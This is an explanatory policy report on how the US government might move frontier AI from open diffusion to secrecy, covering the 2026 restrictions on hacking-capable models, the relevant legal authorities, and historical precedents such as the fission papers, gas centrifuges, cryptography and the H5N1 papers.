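# Events that could lead governments to make frontier AI secret

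## What is the difference between spreading frontier AI and making it secret?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, nearly all American or Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the two countries' share of the computing power behind such systems at about ninety per cent. The skills that make these models useful to a programmer also make them useful to a hacker or a foreign intelligence service.

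Governments have mostly favored diffusion, the spread of the technology to many users, firms and countries. The term also covers policies that promote this spread. The United States pushed diffusion hard in 2025. Then in June 2026 it cut off foreign access to two models, and by December it had asked several companies to pause a line of research. A shift to secrecy would be a lasting change in which a government limits who may use, see, study or publish about frontier AI, beyond the limits companies set themselves. Neither measure yet amounts to such a shift. It could come gradually or through a trigger, an event that makes a government change policy sooner or go further than it otherwise would have. The main candidates are the theft of a model, public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, a major advance in AI by a rival state, a disaster caused by the misuse of AI, and a discovery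 too dangerous to publish.

### What a government could hide

The obvious thing to hide is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the model's outputs. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and no government can recall the copies afterwards. One example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Keeping weights private protects a model only partly, because others can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

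Developers also have algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training better models with the same computing power. These are harder to guard than model weights because a researcher can remember a training method and take it to a new employer, while stealing a model requires moving an enormous file.

A government might also hide what a model can do. Companies already do this temporarily, since they use each major model internally for months before releasing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the model's dangers during that time. Research findings can be dangerous even to people who have no access to the model. If an AI system finds a mathematical weakness in a common cipher, someone who reads a few pages describing it can exploit it without ever using the system.

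The rules governing frontier AI can also be secret. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, a "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Semafor reported that the White House discussed its framework for reviewing such models with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to release the details. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to the text. One critic in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* accepted that officials may have good grounds to classify the benchmark, but wrote, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." That distinction seems right, since a leaked exam paper ruins an exam, but candidates can know the legal consequences of the pass mark and how to appeal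 without harming it. Semafor's columnist thought the government's methods were too immature for there to be much to hide.

### The steps from openness to secrecy

Roughly six steps lead from open release to state secrecy, and less is public after each one. Governments can skip some steps or take two at once.

Restriction starts with a company choosing to withhold a model from the public. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the company gave the model to 20 trusted organisations, later 150, that run much of America's critical infrastructure. No law required Anthropic to limit access, and it still published a long document describing what the model could do.

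The government also tests models in confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, access to major models before and after release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the results. The June 2026 order added a voluntary 30-day review window. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the review may also limit how a company's own employees use the model during that time, which would extend government influence from release to internal use.

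Limits on access come next, either by nationality or to approved partners. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic limited access by nationality. A second letter restored access for a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted a government right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

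The controls described so far apply to products, while a restriction on research topics limits what people may investigate. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, worried in 2026 about AI progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and that the administration asked the labs to pause that work.

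Another step is to require security clearances for staff. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the agency has proposed clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, and that it wants to see any significant finding first. The United States rarely clears non-citizens, so the requirement would exclude most of them from this work, in a field that recruits worldwide.

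The last step is to classify information or move the work into a state project. Classified information is legally marked as secret, and only people with a clearance and a need for it may see it. As of early December 2026, the United States has announced neither classification nor a state project for frontier AI. It has taken measures on the first four steps and is discussing the fifth. But the definition requires a change to last, and several of these measures have been temporary or voluntary.

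### How a limit on access can turn into secrecy

Governments can limit access to frontier AI without making it secret, much as they do with prescription drugs. Most people cannot buy such a drug without a prescription, but any chemist can look up the formula, the trial results and the law governing its sale. When two AI models became unavailable in June 2026, customers knew which ones and roughly why, and Bloomberg published the government's confidential letter within four days. Secrecy also hides this kind of information, so outsiders cannot check whether the limit makes sense.

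Limits on access tend to lead to secrecy, though. A government that restricts models above some level of hacking skill needs a test for that skill, and officials classify the test because it would show an adversary what the government fears and what it can detect. If a large enough set of a model's answers can be used to reproduce part of it, a process called distillation, officials who began by screening customers will start to worry about anyone who collects those answers, including researchers. Nationality rules also force a company to sort its own staff. The June directive at first covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a company that has to track which files employees may open based on their citizenship already has much of a clearance system. Limits on a model also achieve little if someone publishes the method for building another one, which gives governments a reason to restrict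 publication.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that decisions about access are quietly moving out of open politics as a result. This shift is real, but it can be reversed. The Commerce Department relaxed its June limits within three weeks, after changes to the model's safeguards. A government that trusts its controls on users has less reason to silence researchers, so effective access controls might even delay secrecy.

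### American policy before June 2026

The 2026 measures stand out because the same administration had spent the previous year arguing for the opposite. On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to end the Biden administration's measures regulating advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

The largest of the measures dropped was the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted diffusion despite its name. The Biden administration had issued it on 15 January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, with 18 close allies at the top, and placed model weights under export control for the first time. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but not published open-weight models. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*,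 exporters needed a licence for every destination, with a presumption of approval for the favoured allies and of denial elsewhere.

The Commerce Department announced the rule's end on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the department rescinded the rule because it would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and insulted dozens of friendly countries by ranking them second-tier. The bureau promised a replacement, but Woodward and Rogoyski find that none followed. As a result, when Washington wanted to restrict a model in 2026, its export rules had no standing entry for model weights, and it had to improvise by sending a letter to one company.

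The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out more than 90 federal actions and endorsed open-weight models on practical grounds. According to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), startups can use these models without depending on a supplier, businesses and agencies can run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The plan also argued that open models could become world standards and therefore had "geostrategic value", a phrase quoted by FedScoop. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some in the administration were already uneasy about how much China gained from shared American knowledge.

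The plan would spread closed systems through exports. The Commerce and State Departments would work with industry to deliver what the White House called "full-stack" packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to friends and allies. The think tank CNAS (2025) described diffusion of the whole stack as a cornerstone of the strategy. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticized it as an attempt to make other countries dependent on American technology.

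The policy was to sell widely to friendly countries and exclude rivals. On the day it dropped the diffusion rule, the bureau also issued warnings about Huawei's AI chips and about the use of American chips to train Chinese models. Because the policy already excluded some countries, the government could add restrictions later without formally changing its principles.

### Export control

The government's most usable power over a private model comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licenses to export goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's regulations define "export" broadly. A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

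The department can also act quickly and privately by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named activity, with no public comment period first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, often before issuing public rules.

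How far this reaches depends on what the government controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates weights, outputs and access. Weights fit the regulations most clearly, since they are the technology itself. But a closed model's weights never leave the company's servers, so a control on them would mostly affect the firm's own foreign researchers, some of whom may be needed to fix the problem. Outputs might count in some cases, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack tool could qualify.

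It is hard to decide whether access to a running model counts as an export, and this was the question that mattered in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why. A deemed export requires a "release", and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who types a prompt does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce's best reply is probably that access amounts to release because a rival with enough answers can copy the model, which is called distillation. Yet the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, work out the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the distillation argument looks no stronger.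 In January, the House of Representatives had passed a Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote use under export law, and the bill would have little purpose if the law already covered such use. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the June directive on June 23.

Whatever the courts decide about access, the regulations have two further limits. They do not apply to published software and technology, so they cannot bring open weights back under control. They also restrict only dealings with foreigners, so Americans remain free to use, study and discuss a model. The June directive shut out Americans only because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* shows that this sorting would have to cover even foreign contractors whose office software automatically passes requests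 to the model.

### Classification, nuclear data and patents

Ordinary classification rules cover little of what a private lab does. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify information only if it is owned by, produced by, produced for, or controlled by the government. A model that a company trains with its own money and staff meets none of those conditions. The government can still classify its own work on a private model. If the NSA tests the model and writes a report, the report can be secret while the model stays unclassified. A lab's research could also become secret if the lab agrees to do it under a government contract, because the results would then be "produced for" the government and officials could classify them.

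The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material for energy. This "restricted data" is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the law could already apply to AI. A chatbot that gives workable instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating restricted data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. The developer of a closed model can filter out such instructions, so perhaps only the output is secret. But nobody can filter the output of an open-weight model that other people run themselves, so the weights that encode the nuclear information might be born secret too.

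The Act therefore gives the government strong power over a narrow subject. It could block the release of a model that contains too much information about bombs. It does not cover hacking, cryptography or better ways to train neural networks, and only Congress can add a category.

Patent law gives the government a narrower power to impose secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency judges that publication would harm national security. These orders can cover wholly private inventions and last a year at a time, and the agencies can renew them. An inventor who publishes anyway risks prison, but the Act also allows claims for compensation. This power is weak against labs that keep their training methods as trade secrets, because the government learns of inventions from patent applications and these labs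 don't file them for those methods.

### Contracts, emergency powers and free speech

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defence orders ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers how a government might use it to take over frontier development without nationalising any company. If the state commandeered most of the advanced computing capacity, private firms would have too little left to train large models. The paper concedes that whether this is feasible is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

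Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are more sceptical because they read the Act as a tool for securing supplies, which makes it a poor basis for suppressing a technology. Unlike chips, which may be scarce, weights are software that anyone can copy. The Act does let the government demand information, and President Biden relied on it in 2023 when he required developers to share safety test results. Nobody had challenged that order in court by the time President Trump revoked it, so no court decided whether the Act allowed it.

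Contracts avoid most of these problems because the company agrees to the restrictions. A government customer can require secure buildings, cleared staff and some control over publication. People who take a clearance sign a lasting secrecy agreement, and the Supreme Court enforced one against a former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). A company may refuse the contract, but refusing can have consequences. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, a step Rozenshtein considers legally dubious.

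The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to stop people from publishing if they have not agreed to secrecy. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. To win, the government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. It has met that standard for technical information once, in 1979, when a district judge blocked a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. That case ended without a ruling from a higher court after a newspaper printed similar material.

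Mark and Scher expect free-speech protection to differ between training algorithms and weights. Algorithms are probably speech because engineers write, read and discuss them, while weights probably aren't, because they are instructions to a machine and no human reads them. This conflicts with what secrecy would require, since algorithmic ideas leak most easily and also have the most protection. The conflict may be smaller in practice, because the right to publish helps only those who want to publish, and commercial labs already guard their best methods. University researchers and open-weight developers would be the ones to sue.

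Licensing a model's release is easier to defend than classifying research. Courts accept licensing schemes that affect speech if the schemes set clear standards, require prompt decisions, allow judicial review and put the burden of proof on the government. The 2026 framework is unpublished, so it would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear standards if it became compulsory.

Any broad scheme also needs legislation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and in *Loper Bright* (2024) it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing law authorises the government to classify AI research or to require approval before release, and their conclusion carries more weight because they favour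 tight controls on AI.

| Step | What supports it in December 2026 | What would need a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| A company withholds a model | The company's own choice | Nothing |
| Government tests in confidence | Voluntary agreements; perhaps the information powers of the Defense Production Act | A general duty to submit models |
| Limits on access | Export control, firm for weights and doubtful for remote use | Clear power over remote use, and any general limit on Americans |
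| Limits on research topics | Requests and contracts; the Atomic Energy Act for nuclear data | A binding ban, which would face the First Amendment |
| Clearances for staff | Contracts | A requirement for purely private work |
| Classification or a state project | Executive Order 13526 for work the government owns, commissions or controls; the Defense Production Act, in dispute | Classification of private AI research |

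The legal gaps in the right-hand column restrain the government less than they might seem to. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving a letter with a novel legal basis, and the NSA's requests about cryptography had no apparent basis in statute. A company that needs licences, contracts and official goodwill has more reason than a university or a foreign developer to comply with an order it might defeat in court.

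Congress has begun to consider filling some of the gaps. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills pending in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A public regulator could use these powers openly to stop or slow a model.

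## What has made governments turn open research secret before?

Several times since 1939, scientists or officials have tried to make a field secret after researchers had published in it freely. Some attempts failed within months, while others led to restrictions that still apply. Two ideas from political science help compare them.

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments change course when officials recognize a problem, somebody has already worked out a solution, and the political mood favors action. He called the short period when all three coincide a policy window. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied the shocks that can open one, such as oil spills and earthquakes. His "focusing events" are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the public learns of them at about the same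 time as officials. A cyberattack that used AI could be a focusing event, but a worrying result that a lab reports privately to the government could not, because the public would not learn of it at the same time.

### Nuclear fission

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Germany that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had feared something like this since 1933. He had what Kingdon would call a solution years before anyone else saw the problem. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that by 1935 Szilard had proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results privately instead of publishing them.

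In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that they might have to withhold fission results from publication and promising to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. German troops had just occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Enrico Fermi, who thought publication was basic to scientific morality, to hold back similar results from Columbia University. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support.

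Joliot refused, which broke an agreement that nearly everyone else had accepted. His group doubted that every laboratory would honor an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also feared losing credit and funding, and a mistaken news release had made them think that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April the group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

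The American government was slower than the physicists to seek secrecy. When Szilard pressed the official uranium committee for it in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed that journals send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates the proposal to April, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Berkeley describing a step towards plutonium, which drew protests from as far away as Britain. The war had changed scientists' minds about secrecy. As France was falling, the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Within weeks the committee was reviewing American fission papers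 and holding back the sensitive ones, though no law required this and no official took part.

This late censorship probably still had some effect. Fermi's team had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that a chain reaction can continue. They kept the measurement secret at a senior colleague's request. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, which was scarce. Weart thinks publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but this is hard to prove because the German project had other problems too.

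The US government imposed secrecy in 1942, when the Army took over the bomb project, the Manhattan Project, and told most workers only what their task required. APS News (2024) reports that, after the war, three leading physicists debated when to print the papers that the *Physical Review* had withheld. Many appeared in 1946, so the physicists' own secrecy had lasted about six years.

The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 put atomic secrecy on the agenda, and a spy case the next year led Congress to pass a stricter law. An early version of the Atomic Energy Act had a section on the "dissemination" of information. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets, and Congress rewrote the section to cover the "control" of information. The final Act, passed that summer, created the category of restricted data and ended information sharing even with Britain,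 a partner in the wartime project.

President Eisenhower partly reversed the policy in December 1953, when he offered in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations to share nuclear technology for civilian use. By then the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, so secrecy no longer preserved a monopoly, and it was keeping American companies from selling reactors. Congress revised the Act in 1954 to let private firms own reactors and to allow more sharing with allies. The government released more reactor information in 1956 and 1957 but kept weapon design secret.

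### Gas centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the isotope that a bomb needs, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. The Manhattan Project gave up on the method because its machines kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, a prisoner of the Soviet Union, helped solve many of these problems in its laboratories. He later brought what he knew to an unclassified project at the University of Virginia.

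By December 1959, the classification director of the Atomic Energy Commission was arguing that centrifuge designs had to be secret. In *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*, Marshall (1959) feared that the machine's low power use would help an "unfriendly nation" build weapons. In a February 1960 report, Union Carbide, which ran a federal laboratory, estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds of megawatts or more for the existing method (Burr, 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). Such a plant would be easier to hide. With outside help, even a country with little industry could produce bomb material in about eight years.

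The United States could not make the field secret alone, because West Germany had the most extensive program and the Dutch had one too. American officials visited both countries and Britain in July 1960. To the Americans' surprise, the Germans agreed to classify new work, although they worried that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons program. Someone then leaked the talks to a trade journal. West Germany went ahead and announced its decision in October, and the Dutch followed in early 1961.

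Much of the science had already been published, including German data on linking centrifuges together. Officials hoped secrecy would still protect the unpublished practical know-how. John McCone, the commission's chairman, told Congress that control might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". The understanding was still in effect in 2015. It did not stop the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan from stealing centrifuge technology in Europe in the 1970s, and his network later supplied Iran. But Khan also needed years of covert buying to obtain the parts, so a shortage of equipment reinforced the secrecy. Someone who stole model weights would need only enough computing power to run them.

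This secrecy followed a contractor's report rather than a public shock. The report reached a few officials who already had the authority to classify, and the first of the foreign governments announced its decision about eight months later.

### Cryptography from 1975 to 1985

Until the mid-1970s, the NSA had a near-monopoly on American cryptography. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. They had used no classified material, but the NSA considered the technique classified, according to an internal agency history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

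In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, giving only his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing cryptography research might break arms-export law. The agency's director later denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer judged publication legal but advised Martin Hellman to present his students' papers for them, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The talks went ahead in October, and nobody was charged.

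The government then took the firmer step of imposing secrecy orders on patent applicants. In 1978, six months after George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases caused an outcry, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

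Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director from 1977, wanted a law on cryptography modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. But Congress and the Carter administration were trying to loosen Pentagon controls at the time, and the proposal failed. In 1979 Inman warned publicly that open discussion of cryptology could seriously damage the government's ability to intercept foreign messages and protect its own.

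He settled for a voluntary scheme. A study group of academics and the NSA's top lawyer recommended that authors send manuscripts to the agency when they submitted them to journals. Authors could appeal against requests for changes or ignore them. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, which it resolved with the authors. The scheme ran for about a decade and broke down as commercial uses of cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein doubted that it would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and one agency that understood the subject thoroughly. With its 2026 request to AI companies, the NSA returned to the voluntary approach, but far more people work on AI than worked on cryptography then.

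The NSA still had influence over cryptography after its public defeat. It had already persuaded IBM to shorten the key of a national encryption standard from 64 bits to 56, which cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. It also reviewed grant proposals. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two projects would harm national security, and it offered to discuss funding the projects itself. One applicant, Leonard Adleman, feared that NSA money would make the work classified, so he held out for a foundation grant, which he received.

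In early 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, predicted that a "tidal wave" of public anger over technology leaking to the Soviet Union would bring laws restricting publication. That December the White House ordered a review, set out in its *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), to produce a policy protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" science. But in September 1985 President Reagan signed NSDD-189, a directive that kept the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that wanted to control federally funded fundamental research had to classify it, and had to consider doing so before awarding the grant.

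Scientists' arguments had helped. A National Academy of Sciences panel had concluded in 1982 that universities were a minor source of leaks. It also warned that "security through secrecy" would eventually weaken American technology, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). But the directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), allows restrictions under existing statutes, which leaves room for export controls. Critics spotted a loophole at once, according to *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*. The directive also excludes proprietary research, so it offers little protection to a private AI lab's unpublished work.

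Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared. He said that in hindsight he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make it available to protect companies.

### A magazine article and two influenza papers

On 9 March 1979, Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and he issued a longer injunction later that month. The article's writer, Howard Morland, said he had pieced it together from unclassified sources. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a bomb sooner. He reasoned that infringing the magazine's rights by mistake would be less serious than mistakenly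 allowing publication, which could contribute to nuclear annihilation. A judge could apply the same reasoning to any publication with a catastrophic worst case, including some AI research, though Warren also relied on a statute that covers only nuclear data.

The secret lasted about six months. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes how physicists at a federal laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the information. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in another letter, and the government gave up after a newspaper published it. Morland's article appeared in November.

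The dispute over bird flu research moved even faster. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread among ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin and Tokyo had similar results, and the US government had funded both teams. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the two teams' papers only after removing key details. The advice was not binding, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that both journals held the papers back.

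On 30 March 2012 the board changed its mind and voted in favor of publishing both revised papers, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein 2025). New information had made the altered viruses look less dangerous, and a meeting at the World Health Organization had called for full publication. A practical difficulty also influenced the decision. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said that there was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job.

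The government began applying its controls earlier, when it decided what research to fund. From 2013, a federal framework required senior review before the Department of Health funded certain H5N1 experiments, and one of its conditions was that researchers expected to share their results broadly. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and contaminated samples with H5N1, the White House paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The accidents led to new limits on doing the research but not on publishing it. As Epstein points out, these policies cover only research that the government funds, so officials could not simply copy them for privately funded AI labs.

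### Sputnik

A rival's success does not always lead to secrecy. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and Americans could pick up its signal on home radio sets. The launch showed that Soviet rockets might soon be able to carry warheads across an ocean.

The US government responded mainly with money and new institutions. In 1958 it founded the agency now called DARPA to fund advanced military research, created NASA, and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for teaching in science, mathematics and languages. The law that created NASA required it to share information about its work as widely as practicable. The alarm even led Congress to relax nuclear secrecy in 1958 by allowing the United States to share weapons information with Britain again.

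The response also included Corona, a spy-satellite program that Eisenhower approved in February 1958 and the government kept secret until the 1990s. Publicity helped in the competition for prestige and recruits, but a spy satellite worked better if its targets knew little about it. A sudden advance by a rival can therefore lead to more openness in one part of a field and more secrecy in another.

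### What the cases can tell a forecaster

The delays in the table run from the trigger to the first restriction.

| Case | Trigger | Delay | Instrument | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers | The German advance in spring 1940 | Weeks, but 18 months after the discovery of fission | Voluntary review by physicists | About six years, with Army control from 1942 |
| Atomic Energy Act | Hiroshima in 1945, then a spy case | One year | Statute | Still in force, looser for civilian uses since 1954 |
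| Gas centrifuges | Reports on a better design, early 1960 | About eight months | Understanding among four governments | Still in effect in 2015, despite a theft in the 1970s |
| Encryption patents | Patent applications | About six months | Secrecy orders | Months |
| Cryptography papers | Public-key cryptography, 1976 | About five years | Voluntary review by the NSA | About a decade |
| *The Progressive* | A draft article | Weeks | Court injunction | About six months |
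| H5N1 papers | Two research papers, 2011 | About three months | Non-binding advice | About three months |
| Sputnik | A satellite launch, 1957 | Four months, for spy satellites only | Classified program | Until the 1990s |

Focusing events are a poor predictor of secrecy. Sputnik fits Birkland's definition better than any other case in the table, but it mainly affected spending and education. The decision to make centrifuge research secret followed a report that the public never saw. This is probably because public shocks draw in voters and the press, who want visible action, while private warnings go to officials who can restrict information quietly. The Canadian spy case is evidence against this explanation, because public news of it made the 1946 law harsher.

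Kingdon's account fits more of the cases. Szilard's plan failed in 1939, but a similar one succeeded in 1940, after the war had changed the political mood. Inman's bill failed because it lacked support. But the theory is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because once an attempt has failed, a historian can nearly always find a condition that was missing.

A more useful question may be who else could publish. Joliot's group could in 1939, and so could the newspapers in 1979. The centrifuge agreement lasted longer because the few governments that controlled most of the Western work all agreed to it. If the United States made its AI research secret, Chinese developers could still release similar models or methods.

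We can't reliably estimate from these episodes how likely a government is to close a field. Of the six (fission, centrifuges, cryptography, *The Progressive*, H5N1 and Sputnik), two ended with lasting state secrecy over the research in dispute, namely fission and centrifuges. The episodes are not a random sample. They are also not independent, because the centrifuge and *Progressive* cases both grew out of nuclear secrecy law. Even with six independent cases drawn at random from the occasions when a government might have closed a field, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of lasting secrecy would run from about 4 to 78 per cent.

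The selection of cases also distorts the count in two directions. Historians write about fights over secrecy, so technologies that stayed open without much fight, such as the transistor, rarely make the list. Successful secrecy can also go unnoticed. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography before the Stanford group did, and the British government kept their work secret until 1997. Even good inside information may not help much with predicting timing. In 1982 Inman, who had run the NSA, predicted a wave of restrictive laws, but three years later the government committed itself to keeping fundamental research open.

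## Why did the US government restrict AI models that can hack in 2026?

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, its model that can hack, two months before the government did. The general-purpose model, announced on 7 April 2026, was unusually good at finding software flaws. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

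Only members of a new program, Project Glasswing, could use Mythos. They included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). The program was meant to give defenders a head start. Microsoft, for example, could use Mythos to find a flaw and repair it before an attacker with a similar model found it. The head start helps less if companies repair flaws slowly, or if someone else soon releases an equally capable model. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

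Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic counted about 50 initial partners, while Paul Weiss gave the number as 20, and was adding about 150 organizations. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government and others in the weeks before the expansion. Ten days after the announcement, the government restricted the next version of the model.

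### The order that Trump declined to sign

Mythos also pushed the White House towards a policy on frontier models. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, but he called off the signing, saying "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed a revised order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

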